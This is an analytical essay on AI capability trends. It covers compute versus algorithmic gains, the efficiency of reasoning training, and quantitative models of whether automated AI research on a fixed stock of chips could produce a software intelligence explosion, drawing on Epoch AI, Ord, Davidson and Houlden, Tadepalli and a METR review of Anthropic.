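Chess and Hex are useful as evidence because researchers can detect when programs approach the limit of play. In Hex, Jones could see the limit because MoHex plays perfectly, and in chess the rising share of draws gives an early sign of it. There is no perfect player to compare a language model with, so if its scores level off, researchers can't easily tell whether the method has reached its limit, the test has run out of hard questions, or the task itself allows no better answer.

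## Whether leading models have improved without larger training runs

GPT-5 set a new state of the art in August 2025, yet OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), every earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. To keep up that pace, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, by the count in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

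### GPT-4.5 against GPT-5

GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. GPT-4.5 never led the index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that o1 held first place for just over three months, and GPT-4.5 came out during that time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives o1 about 142 points, so GPT-4.5 scored no higher than that, and GPT-5 beat it by about eight points or more. The record rose by 16 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

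GPT-4.5's modest score is consistent with pretraining still working. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and so presumably trained with similar methods. The post extrapolates from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the pretraining compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend. Competitors had found ways to improve their models with less compute. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that he thinks OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

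In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs stopped producing the best models. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, or roughly 56-fold over that period. But Epoch AI estimates that most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and did not clearly beat its rivals.

These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of its 2024 compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. So although GPT-5 is good evidence that the frontier can rise without a larger final run, OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop it than to develop GPT-4.5.

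### How much of the index's rise comes from compute

The index alone can't show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from software, because Ho and colleagues built its scale from benchmark scores, without data on compute or dates. In a separate analysis, they attribute roughly half of the yearly rise at the frontier to better methods.

That share would be larger if the best models' compute really grew only threefold in two and a half years. With the team's average *k* of 0.168, a threefold increase adds

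$$0.168 \times \ln 3 \approx 0.18$$

units of capability. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier rose by about 1.4 over the same period, so compute would explain only about an eighth of the rise. Using the highest of the team's values for *k*, 0.22, raises the share to about a sixth. The remainder includes better methods and data, but also the extra compute that newer models use when they answer, which the formula leaves out.

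The best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, while the compute used to train the best models grew slowly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted the scores of later models. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster.

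The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in pace. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

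### Training on problems with checkable answers

Reasoning training starts with a pretrained model and problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, working through it in words before answering. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Over many rounds, the model becomes more accurate and learns to use much longer chains of reasoning.

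In reinforcement learning, a model learns little from each floating-point operation (FLOP). In pretraining, it gets feedback on every word of the text, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words to get one piece of feedback. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as in pretraining.

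Additional post-training was still good value at first because developers had spent so little on it. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining.

### A tenfold gain on some tests

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pretraining compute. They then found the point on the curve where a model would match o1 and compared its compute with that of GPT-4o, which they took to be o1's starting point. If *s* is the old score, *s*′ the new one and *a* the steepness of the curve, the compute-equivalent gain is

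$$\left(\frac{s'}{1-s'} \cdot \frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/a}.$$

The gain was about 9-fold on GPQA Diamond, the hardest version of the GPQA science questions, and on the order of 10-fold on MATH and a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest. Estimates of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1- to 100-fold, centred on about 10-fold. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

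Near the top of a test, small differences in score greatly change the formula's estimate. If a rise from 50% to 75% is equivalent to using ten times the compute, then on the same curve a rise from 50% to 95% is equivalent to using about 480 times the compute. A rise from 50% to 97% is equivalent to about 1,460 times, so two more points triple the estimated gain. Ho and Berg also note that the largest gains correspond to pretraining runs for which there isn't enough text.

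The estimate may also err in the other direction and understate the gain from reasoning, because their curve, like the MMLU trend used for gpt-oss-20b, covers models whose methods also improved.

On about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Ho and Berg had matching models, reasoning brought essentially no improvement. There was almost none on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found that its first reasoning model brought little improvement in personal writing and text editing. On most of the other benchmarks in Ho and Berg's comparison, scores rose by more than five points.

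Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps least where answers are hard to check or where the model must interpret images. But reasoning models do better on VPCT, which also uses images, and several of them beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers.

### Compute moves into the answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Efficiency gains measured in training compute leave out the cost of these extra tokens, which the developer pays each time someone uses extended thinking.

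A hypothetical model has 100 billion active parameters, was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and writes 500 tokens per answer. Reasoning training adds little to its training compute but makes its answers 30 times longer. In this example, the developer could get the same scores by pretraining with ten times the compute, which would make the model about three times larger.

| Route to the same scores | Training compute | Compute per answer |
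|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training, long answers | about 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Ten times the pretraining, short answers | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |

Reasoning reaches the same scores as the larger pretraining run with a tenth of the training compute, a tenfold gain at fixed performance. That figure excludes the extra compute used per answer. Reasoning saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training but uses about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP more per answer, so after roughly 33 billion answers the extra compute exceeds the training savings.

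Hardware makers are making this kind of use cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute had grown 2.6-fold.

### Ord's estimates

Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attribute roughly equal parts of the gain to training and to longer answers. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes about twice as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord corrected for this by using the same data to compare scores at equal answer length.

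| Test | Points gained at equal length | Further points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

He concludes that reasoning training mainly lets a developer improve performance by using more compute when the model runs. The split between gains from training and gains from longer answers depends on one pair of models. It also depends partly on how the gains are attributed, because the base model could not have made good use of answers 30 times as long without the training.

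Ord then compared how much scores improve with more compute per answer and with more compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's charts for o1 show AIME scores rising with both, but half as steeply with reinforcement learning on a logarithmic scale. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more compute per answer or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later chart that includes o3 is roughly consistent with this, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

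To compare this with pretraining, he uses a rule that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more compute per answer. Matching one GPT generation would then take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He cites Jones's work on Hex for the rule, but Jones found that 10 times more training compute was worth about 15 times more compute per answer. At that rate, 100 times more training compute would be worth only about 225 times more compute per answer, and the required increase in reinforcement learning compute would be about 50,000-fold. Reinforcement learning scales poorly with either figure, but how poorly is very uncertain.

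Early increases were cheap because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training. The table assumes that pretraining compute stays fixed.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Rise in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8x |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5x |
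| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2x |

By Ord's rule, each step adds about 15 points in the middle range of AIME. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that xAI had already reached the third row. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase from the other leading companies. After that, he expected that most progress from added compute would have to come from longer answers.

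A month earlier, Epoch AI had valued reinforcement learning much more highly, writing that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. On Ord's conversion, matching a threefold increase in pretraining would take about 27 times more reinforcement learning. Part of the gap exists because Epoch's figure includes the benefit of longer answers, which Ord counts separately. Ord and Epoch agree that the period when reinforcement learning could be scaled up with little compute was temporary, and Epoch's analysts thought post-training compute could not keep growing at its pace at the time for much more than a year.

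The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* interprets the same period more optimistically. It argues that companies gained about two years of ordinary progress "essentially 'for free'", without faster growth in compute, so they may be able to find other methods that use only a small part of the training budget. The post still predicted a slowdown in 2026–27, but the index has shown none so far. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 ten months later, close to the pace of the previous two years. Ord's estimates could still be right, because the newer models' scores may come from longer answers, better data or larger pretraining runs.

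### Whether reasoning training needs a strong base model

GPT-5 seems to be evidence that models can improve without larger training runs. But reasoning training might work well only on models pretrained above a certain scale, in which case earlier growth in pretraining made its gains possible.

The training procedure can only reinforce successes. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

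$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| Chance of solving the problem on one try | Chance of at least one success in 64 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 99.9% |

A tenfold better base model can therefore make a nearly useless set of problems useful for training. Developers can lower the threshold by starting with easier problems, so the table doesn't imply a fixed minimum size.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time with models like GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He also cites work by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. Forethought calls the evidence for scale dependence "suggestive" but says there is "nothing conclusive".

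Two cases suggest that the threshold, if there is one, lies well below today's largest runs. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 from a smaller base, and gpt-oss-20b reasons well after about as much training compute as GPT-3. However, a small model can also learn to reason from a stronger model's written answers. Small models trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 can do much of the reasoning, but they don't show that a small model could have learned the same skills by trial and error.

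Even if the base model needs to be only moderately large, gains could still depend on growth in reinforcement-learning compute. Ord's figures imply that this compute had increased 10,000-fold by the time of o3. Total training compute barely changed as a result, because reinforcement learning was a small part of it. Gains that seem to have come without scaling may therefore have relied on scaling reinforcement learning very quickly.

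### Anthropic's unreleased models

The newest evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026.

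METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This is weaker than saying that Anthropic improved without larger runs. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, it could still have supplied much of the progress. The finding does make it harder to explain the whole year by one unusually large run, which Benjamin Todd had raised as a possible reason for the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

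According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI systems helping with research, but calls that figure very uncertain. Those systems also use compute, so compute use may again have shifted from the final run to another part of the budget. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement on other tasks.

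Outsiders can't repeat the analysis. A comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that training-compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, than for open models. Epoch AI estimates that company-wide spending at Anthropic is growing fourfold a year, but the size of a training run can't be inferred from company-wide spending. A rise in the index between two closed models could therefore come from more compute, better methods or longer answers, and public scores alone can't distinguish between them.

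According to extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR better data in the form of its training-compute figures and its records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning. The company then removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. Outsiders could estimate how much of the recent gains came from compute if that analysis gave each model's pretraining compute, reinforcement-learning compute and typical answer length alongside its score.

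## What the views imply for progress with compute held fixed

The leading AI companies have kept adding chips, so nobody has observed how fast AI improves when better software is the only source of progress. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips, therefore rely on data from years when compute was also growing. Any new abilities in such an explosion would have to come from better methods, so the forecasts depend on whether compute savings lead to new abilities.

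Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that compute-efficiency gains generally extend the frontier because developers reinvest the savings in larger systems. They note that a developer can instead use the savings to cut costs, as OpenAI mostly did when it replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Companies do both, but they have done so while their compute was growing.

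### From savings to years of progress

Davidson and Houlden simulate automated AI research on a fixed stock of chips. In their simulation, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system is as capable as the person but thinks 30 times as fast. They estimate that software can still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress. They give about a 60% chance that this automation compresses more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into less than one.

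The tenfold yearly growth came from larger training runs and better methods together, while the simulated gains come from methods alone, so the conversion is right only if a tenfold gain from methods adds as much ability as the past mixture did. If it added half as much, 6 to 16 years of progress would become 3 to 8, and three years of progress would take a millionfold gain instead of a thousandfold one. Davidson and Houlden call their assumption arguably aggressive, since developers may have to spend much of their compute on generating good data, but say it could also be too cautious if researchers find methods that scale better than past ones.

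### The returns parameter

Whether progress speeds up or slows down in the simulation depends on the returns to software research, *r*. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*, so efficiency doubles if *r* is 1 and quadruples if *r* is 2.

Let *E* be cumulative research effort and *S* the efficiency of software, so that *S* grows as *E*^*r*. Once AI systems do the research on fixed chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so new effort arrives in proportion to *S*:

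$$\frac{dE}{dt} \propto E^{r}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{E}\frac{dE}{dt} \propto E^{\,r-1}.$$

If *r* is above 1, the growth rate of effort rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

Davidson and Houlden's own version also accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work and for a fixed supply of compute for experiments. They define a doubling of software as any improvement that is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. In this version, each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, and their median for *p* is 0.3. They estimate that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation would make this about eight times faster, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. The table uses these figures and holds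 *r* constant.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.15 | 230 days |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 114 days |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 98 days |
| 2.4 | 0.89 | 70 days |

Even with *r* at 0.6, software improves a thousandfold in under eight months, mostly because of the initial eightfold speed-up. In the full simulation, *r* also falls as software nears its limits, so at the median value of 1.2 progress accelerates only for the first few tenfold gains.

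The estimate of *r* also depends on the step from efficiency to ability. Davidson and Houlden start from image classifiers, whose training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this to 2.8 because a developer can use the saved compute to train a more capable model, which they judge to be worth more than running extra copies. They raise it again to 4 to include improvements after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because training runs stop growing, and to 1.2 because researchers will have used up some of the easier improvements. Without the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, the same adjustments would give about 0.6.

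Davidson and Houlden also estimate *r* from gains in runtime efficiency alone, excluding gains in ability, and get 1 to 2. They conclude that *r* probably exceeds 1 even then. But this estimate omits the reductions that lowered their main estimate from 4 to 1.2, and reducing it by the same proportion would give 0.3 to 0.6. Their case for acceleration therefore relies heavily on compute savings being turned into greater ability.

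### Two corrections that pull apart

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho corrects the published estimates of *r* in both directions. Many assume that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, and faster progress from the same research effort means a higher *r*. He expects the estimates to rise several-fold. Since *r* is a ratio of growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale, going from threefold to tenfold raises it by a factor of 2.1.

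Ho's other correction is to the usual calculation's assumption that researchers produced all of the progress. If much of it came from training a few steep-curved methods at ever larger budgets, researchers contributed less than the calculation implies, and the rest of the progress would disappear if compute were held fixed. He knows of no published model of the explosion that explicitly counts growth in training compute as a source of software progress.

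The comparison in J. Tillman's notes for Forethought gives a rough size for this effect. According to the 2025 version of Gundlach's estimates, efficiency doubled about every 13 months with compute frozen at 10¹⁸ FLOP, instead of every 7. Researchers could not sustain even the 13-month pace, because it includes the one-time switch to Transformers.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives a rough *r*, both with and without Ho's corrections.

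| Measured efficiency gain per year | *r* if research earned all of it | *r* if progress on fixed compute runs at 7/13 of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 10x | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The two corrections nearly cancel when applied together, taking *r* from 1.3 to 1.4, but either one alone changes it substantially. The bottom right entry is the least certain, because much of the difference between threefold and tenfold probably comes from post-training and better data, and nobody has measured how those gains depend on scale. Staff numbers also leave out the other inputs to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites growth in the stock of AI chips of about 3.3-fold a year, and using that as the measure of effort would lower every entry by more than a quarter.

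Davidson and Houlden had already made a similar correction. Their cut from 3 to 1.7 uses the ratio of two doubling times for image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu's 9 months and Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. That ratio is 0.56, almost the same as 7/13. A forecaster who halves their final 1.2 to allow for scale would be making the same deduction twice.

Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he previously thought, though he doesn't think the bottlenecks rule it out. He puts the chance of five tenfold gains in software within a year at about 15%. He thinks researchers could find methods that help a lot without more training compute, but he asks why nobody has found them already. Automated researchers might be good enough to find them. Progress from better data, such as better environments for reinforcement learning, may also depend less on scale than progress from new network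 designs.

Tillman argues that scale-dependence can raise the estimate as well as lower it. If each scale of compute makes new methods available, the pace at earlier scales is a poor guide to what automated researchers would find at the latest one. If an explosion began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, these researchers might find many methods that are unavailable at 10²⁷. This is more a reason to be less certain than a reason to expect fast progress.

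### A year of automated research on fixed chips

Suppose a company's largest training run stays at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a year while AI systems do its research. By the end, its new methods can match the best model from the start of the year with a thousandth of the compute.

If efficiency gains act as extra compute at the frontier, a full-sized run with the new methods achieves what 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would have achieved with the old ones. At tenfold growth a year, that is three years of progress. The company also has to train each new generation, which becomes awkward when methods improve within weeks. Davidson and Houlden's probabilities barely change in a variant where training runs take half as long each time the pace of progress doubles, so that some of the savings go into shorter runs.

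Shorter training runs matter more if efficiency gains depend on growing compute. On a fixed number of chips, halving the length of a run halves its compute, so methods with steeper scaling curves would lose some of their lead over older ones during the explosion. On this view, the thousandfold saving is also much harder to reach. Gundlach's team attributes a 2.6-fold gain over the period they studied to methods that work equally well at every scale, excluding better data and tokenizers. Automated researchers who did all that work in a year would get the same 2.6-fold gain.

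Researchers might instead find a method with a steeper curve than the Transformer's, in which case its measured saving would understate its value. Suppose the new curve were as much steeper than the Transformer's as the Transformer's is than the LSTM's. By the power law used earlier, a method that matched the old performance with a thousandth of the compute would be equivalent to about 15,000 times as much compute in a full-sized run. A fixed supply of chips would make such discoveries rarer if they require large experiments, but it would not make them less valuable.

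If savings mainly help others catch up, the company can rebuild last year's best model with far less compute but can't train a much better one. With compute fixed, it can't do a larger training run to produce a better teacher for distillation. The more efficient model still helps research, because the company can run more copies. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would allow roughly 30 to 1,000 times as many automated researchers, all with the same ability as before.

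Tadepalli doubts that numbers can make up for ability. He points out that standard models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, AI systems can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest. However cheap the automated work becomes, total research effort can't exceed

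$$L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)},$$

where *L* is the number of human researchers and σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. With his value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is about 6 times the human effort when AI systems can do half the tasks, and about 62 times when they can do 80%. Davidson and Houlden's scenario has no such limit because they assume full automation from the start.

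Tadepalli therefore requires, for an explosion on fixed chips, that the compute needed for tasks AI can already do falls fast enough and that the share of tasks AI can do rises fast enough. He calculates a separate return for each, with the same threshold of 1.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return from efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
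| Return from ability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker link, as it was in 80% of the simulations. The catch-up view is a reason to think it is even weaker. Tadepalli's main evidence is that the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed GPQA score has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. If small models improved largely because their teacher models did, as Byrnes argues, that fall would slow once the largest models stopped improving.

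Tadepalli's figure for the return from ability depends on a disputed assumption. He uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon came from software, and he assumes that this part would continue without more training compute. With his other central values unchanged, the share could fall to about 13% before the return dropped below 1. That is a wide margin, but the model leaves out any bottleneck in training compute or experiments.

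If new methods reach levels that compute alone could not, the thousandfold saving is a poor measure of what the year achieved. Researchers might find a method that adds new abilities but barely reduces the compute needed for last year's, and a forecast based on *r* would miss it. They might also spend the year refining a method that is close to its ceiling, saving a lot of compute without producing a better model. Greenblatt similarly distinguishes software gains that raise skill from those that only reduce the compute a model needs. This view gives no forecast of the pace of progress, because such discoveries don't arrive as a steady series of doublings.

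### Experiments and data

Fixed chips also limit how many experiments researchers can run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for compute. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a growing population of automated researchers could make up for the fixed chips by choosing and designing experiments better. In their alternative model, where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, substitutability is about zero, so more researchers without more compute add almost nothing.

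The data can't settle which model is right, because Whitfill and Wu had to construct much of their information on research compute and wages. Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses an intermediate value, under which extra labour always helps but with diminishing returns. The choice of model matters most for the view that gains depend on growing compute, because a method that helps only at scale takes large experiments to discover.

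Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that forecasts of the explosion don't require more training data, because they extrapolate improvements that reach the same capability with less compute and less data. That argument applies to a developer who keeps performance fixed, but one who reinvests the saved compute in a larger effective run needs more text, better text or a method that learns more from each page. Ho's 2024 study attributed most language-model progress to methods of the last kind, but he now calls that evidence weak, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

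The essay gives more weight to two other problems. Developers have improved their data largely by extracting what people already know, for example by paying experts to write out solutions. AI systems that surpass the experts would have to construct better examples themselves, which is possible but requires compute. New methods also lack the millions of tutorials, discussions and programs from which today's models learned about Transformers. AI systems that match human researchers on familiar techniques could therefore fall behind them on newly invented ones.

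The author expects both problems to slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every stage harder by about the same amount. Suppose successive stages would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, they last 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still shorter than the one before. This depends on the slowdown staying constant. If the slowdown factor grew by a third at every stage, all the stages would last equally long. The author would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, but accepts that the explosion "could very plausibly" fail for lack of growing training compute, since halving the pace of progress at fixed compute would halve *r*.

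### The strength of the loop in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the step from efficiency to ability as a quantity to measure. Acceleration on fixed chips requires

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of ability on research} \times \text{effect of efficiency on ability} > 1,$$

where each factor is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If savings only help others catch up, the last factor is close to zero and no amount of research talent can sustain the loop. This differs from Davidson and Houlden's efficiency-only estimate, in which extra copies alone can drive acceleration.

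The paper calculates that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reported gains among AI engineers since the launch of coding agents suggest a figure of roughly 9%. By that estimate, the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, although the figure had been rising. The threshold depends on how fast efficiency improves for a given research effort. If progress on fixed compute ran at half the measured pace, the threshold would double to about 30%.

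The loop could also become self-sustaining for a narrow set of abilities. AI systems might get rapidly better at optimising training code, where results are easy to check, while improving much more slowly at most other work. These rapid gains can run out. If a process already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. And if AI systems can improve only one of two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, total efficiency can at most double.
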